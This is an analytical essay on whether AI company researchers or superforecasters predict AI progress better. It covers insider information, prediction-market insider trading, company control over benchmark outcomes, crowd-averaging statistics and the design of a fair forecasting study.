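Amodei and Zuckerberg both overestimated the pace of progress, while Alexander Wei underestimated it. Wei worked on the OpenAI system that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Announcing that result on X, he recalled that in 2021 Steinhardt, his doctoral adviser, had asked him to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic. His forecast was at least 67 percentage points too low, compared with about 45 for the forecasters Steinhardt commissioned that year.

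Wei was a student when he made the forecast, so it shows little about how company researchers predict. But it does show that someone able to help build such a system could, four years earlier, badly underestimate how soon one would exist. We know about the forecast only because Wei told the story, and it was worth telling because he was so wrong.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes AI progress period by period. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland has a strong forecasting record. The scenario includes some numerical predictions, which the authors later compared with events. They found that progress on these measures in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and have since revised that figure towards 75%. Developments that take twelve months in the scenario would take about eighteen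 and a half months at 65% of the pace, or sixteen at 75%.

The forecasters deserve credit for publishing a result that went against them, although they also chose how to measure the pace of progress. The grading doesn't show that they were miscalibrated, because the scenario describes only one path and they thought later dates were quite likely too. If they had given a one-in-four chance to progress at least as fast as in the scenario, they should have expected slower progress. We would need their probabilities for each milestone to say more about their calibration.

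### Why these statements can't give a calibration curve

A calibration curve requires stated probabilities, and only one of the eight predictions includes one. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI systems would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do any work a person can do remotely on a computer. He said this would take two years, three, or "maybe four". A 75% forecast for March 2027 is a much stronger claim than the same forecast for March 2029. His probability may not have applied to the dates, since the alternative he described was that the technology might stop improving.

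If an analyst assigned numbers to words such as "probably" and "plausible", the results would mostly reflect the analyst's choices. Eight forecasts would also be too few for a reliable result, especially since several of them depend on how quickly AI coding agents improve.

The chief executives who make public predictions don't represent AI company researchers. They talk to journalists and investors as part of their job, and they gain if people expect fast progress. A researcher who thinks next year's model will be slightly disappointing has little reason to say so in public. Averaging more executives' predictions wouldn't correct for this, because the researchers' opinions would still be missing.

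People also remember bold predictions more than cautious ones. In the same conversation in March 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic's models might reach the company's third safety level that year, meaning they could help an unskilled person with weapons that now require expert training. Two months later, Anthropic applied that level's safeguards to a new model as a precaution, without having established that the model had reached it. This cautious and roughly accurate forecast attracted far less attention than the one about 90% of code. A collection of famous predictions will therefore contain too many bold ones, which fail more often.

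Forecasters' later recollections can't replace a record of what they predicted. In a later interview with Patel, Amodei looked back over three years and said that the technology had advanced "about as I expected", give or take a year or two, though he wasn't sure he would have predicted the specific direction of code. An error of a year or two is modest in a ten-year forecast, but it is longer than the whole period covered by his prediction about code.

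Internal forecasts would be much better evidence. A company could ask a few hundred researchers for probabilities on the same questions and publish their scores once the answers were no longer secret. No AI developer seems to have published such scores.

Redwood Research suggests that Anthropic or Amodei make predictions three to twelve months ahead, with clear rules for settling them. These could cover which software tasks AI will do without help, or how much it will speed up the company's engineers. The author worries that criticism like his gives executives a reason to stop making specific predictions, and he promises to praise those who make them. OpenAI's post could supply questions for such forecasts, because the company plans to keep reporting on its progress. For example, OpenAI already counts agent-workdays, so its researchers and a group of superforecasters could both predict how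 many it will use per human workday next August.

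## What company staff know, influence and stand to gain

Superforecasters have to predict what next year's AI models will do, while some AI company researchers have already used early versions and a few help decide when to release the models. Many of these researchers also hold shares that gain value when investors expect AI to advance quickly. Working at an AI company can therefore raise or lower someone's forecasting score even if they judge evidence as well as a superforecaster does.

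### Results that staff see first

Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament both included questions about MMLU scores. One person who took part in both wrote, in a comment on Steinhardt's 2023 review, that he had withdrawn from the MMLU question, among others, because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. He didn't explain how he knew, but he could have worked at OpenAI or tested the model for the company as an outsider.

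If he already knew the result when Hypermind's forecasts closed in August 2022, he could have beaten the median forecast by about 14 points without any forecasting skill. By withdrawing, he may also have made his group in the tournament look less accurate than it was. When people with inside information regularly withdraw, a contest loses their forecasts on the questions where they would score best.

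Knowing about unreleased models can make a company researcher's forecasts more accurate. Suppose 100 questions ask whether any AI system will publicly pass some threshold by the end of the year. Outsiders give each event a 40% chance, and 40 of them happen. A researcher knows that her employer's unreleased models have already passed 20 of the thresholds. She raises those forecasts to 95%, allowing a 5% chance that the company doesn't publish in time, and 19 of the 20 events happen. She lowers her forecasts for the other 80 to 26%, and 21 of those events happen, which is also 26%.

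Her Brier score is 0.16, and the outsiders' is 0.24. Neither has any calibration error, so the whole difference is in resolution. Her lead is proportionally about as large as the superforecasters' lead over trained teams midway through the Good Judgment Project's questions, but hers comes from reading her company's test results.

Her judgement matters more on the other 80 questions. A less careful researcher might leave her forecasts for those at 40%, forgetting that a threshold is less likely to be passed this year if her own company hasn't passed it yet. This would make her miscalibrated and worsen her score to 0.18. Her score would still be much better than the outsiders', so someone who compared only total scores wouldn't notice the mistake.

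Developers rarely say how long they have had a model before they release it, so estimates of their lead over the public are rough. If the commenter knew GPT-4's result before the tournament ended in October 2022, he knew it at least four and a half months before it was published in March 2023. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the length of research-like tasks AI systems can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a model four and a half months from release could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the best public model could, and the difference would be larger if progress were faster.

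Early test results should help staff most on questions that resolve soon, because four and a half months is more than a third of a one-year forecast but only an eighth of a three-year one. Some of their other private information, such as plans for future training runs, may stay useful for longer. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the companies own the most informative data on how much AI contributes to AI research, including productivity measurements and records of code changes.

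### Forecasting with secrets

Readers of the comment disagreed about whether people with inside information should take part. One thought prediction markets should encourage them to, because this makes the predictions more accurate. Another replied that OpenAI's employees and early testers have a duty to keep its secrets, and that using them in a forecast wrongs OpenAI, whatever the effect on the market.

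Forecasts can reveal confidential information. If a known employee raises their forecast that a model will pass a test from 40% to 95% overnight, readers will guess that one already has. Combining forecasts doesn't always hide this. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel began with only 20 people at five leading companies, so two or three people could visibly move a company's median if the institute published one for each company. Organisers could keep such forecasts private until the answer is public, although some employers might still forbid their staff to take part.

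The same dispute has arisen over prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where far more money is at stake. Traders there buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with these markets, according to a Wired report relayed in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as possible insider bets on OpenAI, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Thirteen accounts less than 40 hours old bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser.

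Other cases are less clear. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The timing is suspicious, but with thousands of people trading, some outsiders will make well-timed bets by luck, and anyone who searches for such bets will find them.

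In May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against a Google software engineer who had allegedly used confidential company data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets were on Google's search rankings for 2025, not AI. Gizmodo reports that the same account had won more than $150,000 on the launch day of Gemini 3.0, one of Google's AI models. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention that bet, which may have been a good guess rather than insider trading.

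Two details of the search case also bear on AI forecasts. *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the engineer allegedly bet on one musician to top the rankings, then placed new bets when the internal data began to favour another. Inside information can therefore mislead people early on. Google said he used a tool available to all its employees, although an FBI official described his access as "elevated". If Google is right, valuable private information isn't limited to senior staff.

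Rules on trading with inside information in prediction markets are changing quickly. OpenAI prohibits employees from using its confidential information for personal gain and now explicitly includes prediction markets. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) found that few of the more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other businesses its reporter contacted had explicit rules. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reports that Apple has since introduced some. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised the site for giving people a financial reason to reveal what they know. Grantham-Philips reports that Polymarket has since barred users from trading when they might hold confidential information or could influence the outcome.

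People also disagree about whether insiders make markets more accurate. Dubach argues in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that when insiders trade, professional traders protect themselves by offering worse prices, casual traders leave, and the market loses as much accuracy as the insiders added. Even if Dubach is wrong, the gain in accuracy can come too late to be useful. In the browser case, any improvement in the price came less than two days before OpenAI's public announcement.

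Insider trading also complicates comparisons between company staff and generalists. A researcher might use a Polymarket price to represent what informed outsiders believe, but the price in a market about an OpenAI release date may partly reflect bets by OpenAI employees. If staff then predict no better than the market, it could be because some of them had already moved the price.

### Outcomes that companies control

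Companies influence many of the results that forecasters try to predict, starting by choosing which benchmarks to work on. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, and that Anthropic often puts this benchmark first when it announces a model. Staff who know their employer's targets have a reason to expect faster gains on them, but the company's effort may still fail. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey cited this effort as a reason for high forecasts, and the median forecast was too high.

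According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI funded the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this. OpenAI's involvement became public only on the day it announced the result of its o3 model.

That access put outside forecasters at a disadvantage, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained its models on the problems. Until the announcement, outside forecasters had neither o3's score nor a good clue that such a score might be coming. A company that pays for a benchmark probably intends to use it, so an OpenAI researcher who knew about the arrangement could reasonably have given a higher forecast even without seeing any test results.

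Developers also choose how to test their models and which results to publish. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that developers often use unusual prompts in their own tests, and that independent testers often get substantially lower scores. For LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' preferences, Meta changed the model itself. It submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation and that differed considerably from the one it released. When a forecasting question accepts scores like these, forecasters have to predict the company's choices about testing and publishing as well as its technology.

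One Polymarket contract combined several such results. According to Struct, a site that lists these contracts, it would pay out only if Gemini 3 scored at least 40% on both FrontierMath and another difficult test, Humanity's Last Exam, and a Google model led the chatbot rankings at the end of January 2026. If outsiders gave each of the three conditions an independent 60% chance, they would give the contract a 22% chance of paying out. A Google employee who learned early that Gemini 3 had reached 40% on both tests could raise that estimate to 60%. An employee who could also influence which model Google entered in the rankings might raise it further.

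OpenAI has even more control over how questions about its risk levels resolve, since it sets those levels itself. An employee who helps set them can predict them very accurately without understanding the risks any better than a superforecaster does.

A researcher can correctly predict when a model will be ready but be wrong about when the company will release it. Several developers delayed or cancelled releases in 2026. One contract that year, also listed by Struct, was on whether Google would make its Gemini 3.5 model available to the general public by 30 April. Private access and closed tests didn't count. Suppose a Google researcher had seen the model working in March and gave a 95% chance that it would be ready by the end of April and a 95% chance that it would be publicly released by then. If the model was ready in time but Google held it back until the summer, the researcher's Brier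 penalty would be 0.0025 for the first forecast and 0.90 for the second. An outsider who had given the release a 40% chance would have a penalty of 0.16.

The researcher mistakenly assumed that a working model would be released on time. If she thought Google had only a 60% chance of releasing a finished model on time, her forecast for the release should have been 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. Even senior researchers may not know how likely a delay is, because it can depend on safety tests that nobody has run yet or on a competitor's plans.

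Delays also affect benchmark questions, since most count only published results. If companies hold back their best models, published results will improve more slowly than the technology does. Forecasters who expected slow progress will then score well even if they were wrong about what AI can do. This would tend to help superforecasters, who expected slower progress than the experts did in the 2022 tournament, although the gap has since narrowed.

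Sometimes a forecast influences the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The semiconductor industry built its technology plans around that pace, and Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An AI company's internal targets could work similarly if managers give the projects behind them more staff and computing power. If managers give each of their own plans a 90% chance and complete nine out of ten, they are well calibrated about those plans, but this is little evidence of how well they would predict a competitor's progress.

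### Money, advocacy and colleagues

Incentives could bias staff forecasts in different directions:

| Influence | Expected bias | Where it should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the employer | Progress too fast | Statements that investors hear |
| Recruitment and fundraising | Progress too fast, with the employer ahead | Executives' interviews and announcements |
| Fear of regulation or scrutiny | Dangerous abilities too far off | Questions about cyberattacks and risk levels |
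| Safety advocacy | Progress too fast, to show urgency | Forecasts aimed at governments |
| Colleagues with the same assumptions | Shared errors in either direction | Questions on which recent trends may not continue |

The financial stakes can be very large. Before Anthropic went public, CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* gave a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Figures in *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investment site, imply that the company was worth about $1.1 trillion at its issue price of $83 a share. An employee who owned 0.001% of the company would have held about $11 million in shares, and a 10% rise in the share price would have added about $1.1 million. Steinhardt's contest, by comparison, paid about $20 per person per question.

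One employee's answer to a survey has no effect on the share price, so the financial motive should affect public statements much more than confidential forecasts, unless people come to believe what they have an interest in saying. The limited evidence fits this. Amodei's and Zuckerberg's public predictions were mostly too early, whereas the industry experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel didn't expect faster progress than the other experts. But the executives and panelists were different people answering different questions. A better test would compare the same employees' public statements with their confidential forecasts.

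Even if staff with more shares forecast faster progress, the shares might not be the cause. People who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to join an AI company and keep its stock. To separate the two explanations, a study would need forecasts from the same people before and after they joined the company or sold their shares.

The argument that recruitment or fundraising biases forecasts is also based mainly on motive. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. This gives executives a reason to be optimistic in public, but an exaggerated forecast can also become a little less wrong because people acted on it.

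A company that expects regulators to react may instead prefer to play down dangerous abilities. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected fear of scrutiny to hold down published scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench, but high scores appeared anyway. The same fear might still affect what staff say about abilities that no public benchmark measures.

People who worry about AI safety might exaggerate the pace of progress to make governments act sooner, but they might forecast cautiously because a failed prediction would make them less credible. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who worried most and least about AI mostly agreed on the shorter-term indicators, which is some evidence against a large bias in near-term forecasts.

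The AI Digest survey supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI reports that three quarters of respondents saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. It also thinks the respondents probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else, yet they underestimated AI companies' revenue. They overestimated public concern about technology, and some of those with the highest forecasts expected worries about AI safety to spread. They may have assumed that the public would come to share the concerns of their social circle, but this error was about public opinion, not technology.

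Sarma and colleagues warn that developers and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Company researchers read many of the same internal results and discuss them with the same people, so they may all overestimate how long a successful method will keep working. Superforecasters have shared habits too, such as a preference for basing forecasts on past frequencies. But Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI.

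### Measuring skill or getting the best forecast

If the aim is to find out which group has better judgement, both need the same information. Superforecasters could be given the company's internal results under a confidentiality agreement, with everyone answering the same questions. A simpler method is to ask OpenAI's staff about Google's models and Google's staff about OpenAI's, which also removes most of their control over the outcome. Some private information would remain, because people move between companies and talk to each other.

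Such a study should try to remove the unfair advantage of access to results that the other group couldn't see. It shouldn't try to remove technical understanding, because one purpose of the comparison is to find out how much that helps. For example, when Steinhardt estimated what would happen if someone combined two published improvements, he used knowledge that anyone could have acquired by reading the papers.

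Forecasts used to plan for the next generation of AI systems would be less accurate if they excluded what company staff know. Businesses have long tried to use their employees' knowledge to make forecasts. *The Future Is an Asset*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, reports that Google was experimenting with internal prediction markets by 2005, that Ford has tested similar systems, and that such markets reduced forecasting errors by as much as 25% compared with experts' forecasts. That figure is the best result, not the average, and the markets weren't about AI progress. But internal markets avoid the problem of confidentiality, because the prices can stay inside the company.

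AI developers could run similar markets on their own test results and release dates and share the prices confidentially with a government. I expect OpenAI's researchers would beat any group of superforecasters on a question about the company's next model if the question settles in three months.

For forecasts three years out, early test results help much less, and judgement and incentives matter more. Planners should also check whether the people they ask control the outcome. When OpenAI's staff say when OpenAI will release a model, they are partly describing a plan the company can change, but they can only forecast when Google will release its next one.

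## Aggregation, timing and the number of independent questions

Even if company researchers and superforecasters had the same information and incentives, a study's method of combining their forecasts or its choice of dates and questions could make one group look better.

### What averaging does to a score

Suppose each forecaster's probability misses the best possible probability by a random error with variance σ², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ. If m of them average their forecasts, the error variance of the average is

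ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m

The first term is the error everyone shares, and averaging can't remove it. The second term shrinks as the group grows. In the table, σ² is 0.04, which means a typical error of 20 percentage points.

| Forecasters averaged | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 5 | 0.0176 | 0.0272 | 0.0336 |
| 10 | 0.0148 | 0.0256 | 0.0328 |
| 30 | 0.0129 | 0.0245 | 0.0323 |
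| 60 | 0.0125 | 0.0243 | 0.0321 |

This variance adds directly to the expected Brier score. With a correlation of 0.3, sixty people together therefore beat one equally skilled person by 0.0275, almost twice the improvement from training alone midway through the Good Judgment Project's questions. If someone compares one researcher's prediction with the median of sixty superforecasters, a gap of that size doesn't show who has better judgement.

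When the Forecasting Research Institute compared single language models with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, a reader objected and asked it to compare one model with one forecaster, or a crowd with a crowd. Metaculus compares groups in the contests that *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarises, where a team of its professional forecasters competes with a team of the best bots.

A difference in size between two crowds matters much less than the difference between a crowd and an individual. Some questions in the 2022 tournament had as few as five AI experts and about 30 superforecasters. By the formula, the larger crowd gave the superforecasters an advantage of about 0.005.

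A correlation of 0.3 is probably optimistic. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, derive the same formula and fit it to a long-running quarterly survey of US economic forecasters. The best-fitting correlations are about 0.8 for growth forecasts and 0.6 for inflation forecasts. Five to ten forecasters provide most of the available gain. At a correlation of 0.8, sixty forecasters improve on one by only 20%.

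*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) discusses an earlier result that one more expert usually adds very little if their errors resemble everyone else's. Under the formula for correlated errors, an unlimited crowd is only as accurate as 3.3 independent forecasters when the correlation between errors is 0.3, and 1.25 when it is 0.8.

Researchers at one company read the same internal results, so their errors may also be more correlated than the superforecasters' errors. If the correlations are 0.6 and 0.3, and individuals in both groups are equally good, the average of ten researchers' forecasts has an error variance of 0.0256, compared with 0.0148 for ten superforecasters. A study that reported only medians would then find the superforecasters ahead, while one that reported only individual scores would find a tie. Both results would be correct, but a planner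 who can ask ten people needs the comparison of medians, and anyone interested in individual judgement needs the individual scores.

For the same reason, a mixed crowd can beat either group. Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each group but only 0.1 between researchers and superforecasters. The average forecast of ten researchers and ten superforecasters then has an error variance of 0.0094, compared with 0.0134 for twenty people from one group. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) shows that the best person to add to a crowd can be someone less skilled whose errors differ from the others'.

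The formula leaves out bias. If everyone's forecasts are ten points too low, the shared error adds 0.01 to the expected score however many people take part. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a sports betting experiment in which participants shared a bias. The crowd's average wasn't particularly accurate, but it was still more accurate than the typical participant. The AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament fit this pattern, since taking the median improved accuracy a great deal overall, but the medians on AI were still too low.

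A small crowd of skilled forecasters can be more accurate than a much larger ordinary crowd. *Crowd Prediction Systems* compared crowds of 122 and 139 superforecasters with ordinary crowds more than three times as large, using 136 questions from the Good Judgment Project's last year. The superforecasters' combined forecasts had Brier scores about 0.022, or 21%, lower. (The paper reports Brier scores on a scale twice as large.) A plain average of the superforecasters' forecasts was also more accurate than the most elaborate formula for combining the ordinary crowd's forecasts. That formula used only the most recent 20% of forecasts and gave the most accurate person 16 times the weight of the median one.

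In the polls, where people stated probabilities directly, this lead came entirely from resolution. The superforecasters' calibration error was 0.0045, compared with 0.0040 for the ordinary crowd. In the prediction markets, the superforecasters were worse calibrated than the ordinary crowd.

These calibration figures describe corrected forecasts. An average of many forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, because each person knows only part of the relevant information, so the project moved its averages further from 50%. An average of 70% became 78% for the ordinary crowd and 75% for the superforecasters. If a study corrected only one group's average, any difference in measured calibration between the groups would reflect the correction as much as the forecasters' own calibration.

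### The 30% claim about intelligence analysts

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the research consultancy Arb, calls it a misconception that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30% even though the analysts had classified information. People often cite this claim. For the review, Arb spent about two person-weeks in 2022 collecting studies that compare forecasters with experts.

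A Washington Post column published the 30% figure in November 2013. Later accounts usually cite an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues as evidence for it. The study compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts on 139 questions with prices in a prediction market where analysts traded. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market prices.

That method weighted forecasters by their past accuracy, among other things, and pushed the result away from 50%. The analysts' forecast was simply the market price. Goldstein's team had also picked the best of about twenty methods after seeing the results, although they replied that several others came within 2% of it. Arb found that the project's own prediction market had done about as well as the analysts' market. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by the same two authors as the review, puts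 the project's lead in a fair comparison at a statistically insignificant 10%. A plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Forecasters from one project therefore finished far ahead of the analysts, roughly level with them or behind them, depending on who combined the forecasts and how.

Arb's review at first wrongly attributed the winning forecasts to superforecasters. Arb changed the text after a commenter pointed out that the forecasts came from thousands of regular forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. The company Good Judgment later confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters.

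Two of the company's staff, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, then replied in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*. They accept that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion and that there are no data comparing superforecasters directly with the analysts. Instead, they offer an indirect comparison, in which a prediction market of superforecasters did about as well a year later as the method that had beaten the analysts. But the company found only that the difference wasn't statistically significant, which doesn't prove equal accuracy, and nobody knows how the analysts would have done in that later year. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler also note that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when the column appeared, so the column's 30% can't have been the study's final result.

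An April 2024 draft of *Crowd Prediction Systems* still states that elite forecasters were more accurate than analysts with classified information.

The analysts also may not have been experts on these questions. One commenter on Arb's review noted that a specialist in Horn of Africa politics may have been betting on the price of the rouble.

Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was an unpublished extension of work on infectious disease, and the forecasters led by about 3%. IFP describes a project with the same result on 217 disease questions, in which experts who also had forecasting experience did best. IFP adds that studies in this field often don't control for crowd size or for how often people updated their forecasts.

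Arb suspects that expertise matters more in a technical field like machine learning, and suggests looking for competent researchers who are keen on forecasting. It gives this only 40% confidence. One author helps run the forecasting group Samotsvety, so he has no obvious interest in doubting the advantage of generalist forecasters.

### Dates, updates and effort

Forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) measured this effect using market prices that the Forecasting Research Institute had collected for its ForecastBench test. Over 3,175 settled questions, prices on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for prices from ten days earlier. The difference of 0.0076 is about a third of superforecasters' lead over ordinary crowds in the project's last year.

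The questions covered many subjects, and about half of the market questions in the test had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so there was often little left to learn. On AI questions, one announcement can improve a forecast much more than ten ordinary days of news. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 20 points closer to the actual result among people who answered after OpenAI announced o3. When the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon in spring 2026, METR published a result that doubled the record three days before the survey closed, so panelists who answered on the last day could have known about a result that was unavailable in the first week.

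If superforecasters tend to answer late because they spend longer on research, they will look more perceptive than company researchers who answer promptly. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the 2022 tournament's forecasts over about four months, and Minerva was released during that time, so the date of each forecast matters there too.

Updating has a similar effect. The Good Judgment Project scored people on every day that a question was open and carried their last forecast forward until they changed it. Suppose two people both give an event 40% on the first day of a 100-day question. Halfway through, news arrives that makes the event 90% likely, and it then happens. Someone who immediately updates to 90% gets an average Brier score of 0.185, and someone who never updates gets 0.36, even though they may have judged the original evidence equally well.

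In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment complains about the opposite problem. The superforecasters whose 2024 forecasts serve as the human standard on ForecastBench worked largely alone and updated little, though Good Judgment considers discussion and updating essential to its method. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure what Good Judgment sells. But a busy AI company researcher will probably answer a survey only once, so superforecasters' single forecasts are the right comparison.

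Paying researchers and superforecasters equally doesn't guarantee equal effort. The project gave participants who made at least 25 forecasts a gift certificate, worth $150 in the first year and $250 later. Many volunteers would have taken part for less, but a researcher at a leading AI company could probably earn $250 in a couple of hours. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median superforecaster spends about twice as long on a survey as the median expert. To test how much effort matters, a study could ask a random half of each group to spend ten minutes on every question and the other half to spend thirty.

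### Which questions

Suppose a study includes 100 questions about whether AI systems will pass certain benchmark scores within two years, and they pass 85 of those scores. The study also includes 100 questions about how widely firms will adopt AI, what governments will do about it, and whether AI will reach some harder milestones, and 25 of these events happen. The table shows the Brier scores of three imaginary forecasters.

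| Forecasts | Benchmarks | Other questions | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on everything | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 40% on everything | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 85% on benchmarks, 25% on the rest | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

On the benchmark questions alone, the forecaster who says 80% to everything scores very well, about as well as the one who understands the difference between the two kinds of question. When the other questions are added, the forecaster who always says 80% comes last. Scores on a set made up only of benchmarks that rose quickly can't show whether a forecaster knows about AI or just expects everything to happen soon.

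A question set can easily favor forecasters who expect fast progress by accident, because people write questions about benchmarks that are attracting attention, and benchmarks attract attention when scores on them are rising. A set can also favor forecasters who expect little to happen if it includes many questions about unlikely events, as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament did.

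Adoption questions test whether a forecaster knows how long a working technology takes to spread. Questions about regulation require some knowledge of politics, which probably helps superforecasters. Questions about milestones that AI might fail to reach are the best test of the researchers, who ought to know which problems are still hard. Steinhardt's series contained only one such question, on robustness to altered images. Each type may favour a different group, so when a study reports only a total score, which group does better depends partly on the mix of questions.

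The share of easy questions also matters, because almost any two groups will get similar scores if most questions are nearly settled when asked. Dominus found that the average forecaster's score relative to the market price was about 0.035 better on the most uncertain questions than on the nearly settled ones. That difference is about twice the superforecasters' whole lead over the market price, which was 0.017.

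### How many questions

To compare two groups on the same questions, an analyst can subtract one group's Brier penalty from the other's on each question and average the differences. Suppose the true average difference is 0.02 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. These inputs are illustrative. For an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level, the number of independent questions has to be

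(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.02²

which is about 440. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power.

A difference of 0.02 is a realistic target, because it is close to the superforecasters' lead over ordinary crowds. The standard deviation is harder to choose. The standard errors in *Crowd Prediction Systems* imply roughly 0.08, which would reduce the number of questions needed to about 130. But that study compared large crowds whose forecasts were often close together. On the four AI results from the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' and experts' penalties differed by 0.12 to 0.32. A pilot study with the actual groups would give a better estimate than any of these.

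AI questions also come in clusters. If one new model raises scores on ten coding benchmarks, the ten questions about those benchmarks aren't ten independent tests. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.3 between the differences in a cluster, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, from 440 to about 1,630. By the same arithmetic as for averaging forecasters, ten related questions are worth 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 3.3. Adding questions on new subjects is therefore better than adding more about coding.

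Existing studies are far smaller. Even if the tournament's 38 settled questions were independent, they would give 80% power to detect only differences of about 0.07 or more. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions that Alur and colleagues compared their forecasting system with market prices on 64 questions and said this was too few to tell the two apart. Metaculus's contests show how much results can vary between sets of questions. Its professionals beat the bots in four successive quarters by 9 to 20 points, but one of the four margins wasn't statistically significant.

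Adding more questions can't fully solve the problem if they all cover the same few years. If one group expects faster progress than the other on almost everything, an unexpected breakthrough shifts nearly all the differences in accuracy in that group's favour. If this creates a correlation of just 0.02 between the differences on every pair of questions, the standard error of the average difference can't fall below 0.021, however many questions are asked. That is larger than the difference the study is meant to detect. The study could still show which group was more accurate in those years, but predicting which will be more accurate in the next few would require repeating the comparison in periods when AI progressed at different speeds.

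### A fair test

A test with enough power would need about 100 technical staff from at least three frontier developers and about 50 superforecasters with records from scored tournaments. Half of the staff, chosen at random, would get an hour of probability training before they start, to show whether any weakness in their forecasts is easy to fix.

The organisers would run a round every six months for four years. Each round would have 200 questions that settle in six months to two years, with ten questions on each of 20 subjects. If everyone answers 40 questions chosen at random, each question gets about ten forecasts each from trained staff, untrained staff and superforecasters. By the end there would be 1,600 questions in 160 clusters, close to the 1,630 questions in the example.

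Each round's questions would be divided equally among benchmarks, adoption and revenue, regulation and company conduct, and milestones that AI might well fail to reach. Good Judgment wants public and private decision makers to nominate the topics in contests of this kind, which would stop the researchers or the superforecasters from choosing subjects that suit them. The organisers would write the settlement rules before anyone forecasts and score every question, including those where nothing happened.

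Everyone would answer during the same three days with the same background information, and the organisers would record how long each person spent. A month later, participants would have another three days to revise their forecasts, and the organisers would score the revised forecasts separately. Good Judgment also proposes showing forecasts on an open dashboard, but for this test they should stay private until the round closes so that the groups can't copy each other.

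Before answering each question, participants would declare whether they know anything relevant that isn't public, without saying what it is. The organisers would keep these declarations sealed until the question settles, then publish scores with and without the forecasts of participants who declared such knowledge.

For aggregate scores, the organisers could borrow a method from Diebold and colleagues, who drew thousands of random crowds of each size and averaged the forecasts within each crowd. Doing this separately for staff and superforecasters would show how each group's score changes as crowd size rises from one to ten. The organisers could then compare the two groups both as individuals and as crowds of equal size. They would apply the same averaging rule to everyone, and could also score mixed crowds of five staff and five superforecasters.

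The baseline would be a simple rule, fixed in advance, that extends the past year's trend and bases its margin of error on its past errors. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a similar rule. If forecasters in both groups failed to beat the baseline again, it would matter little which group was more accurate.

The organisers should also name their main comparison in advance, for example untrained staff against superforecasters in crowds of ten, because if they make enough comparisons, someone will win by luck. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench against the market price, and two appeared to beat it, about as many as chance alone would produce.

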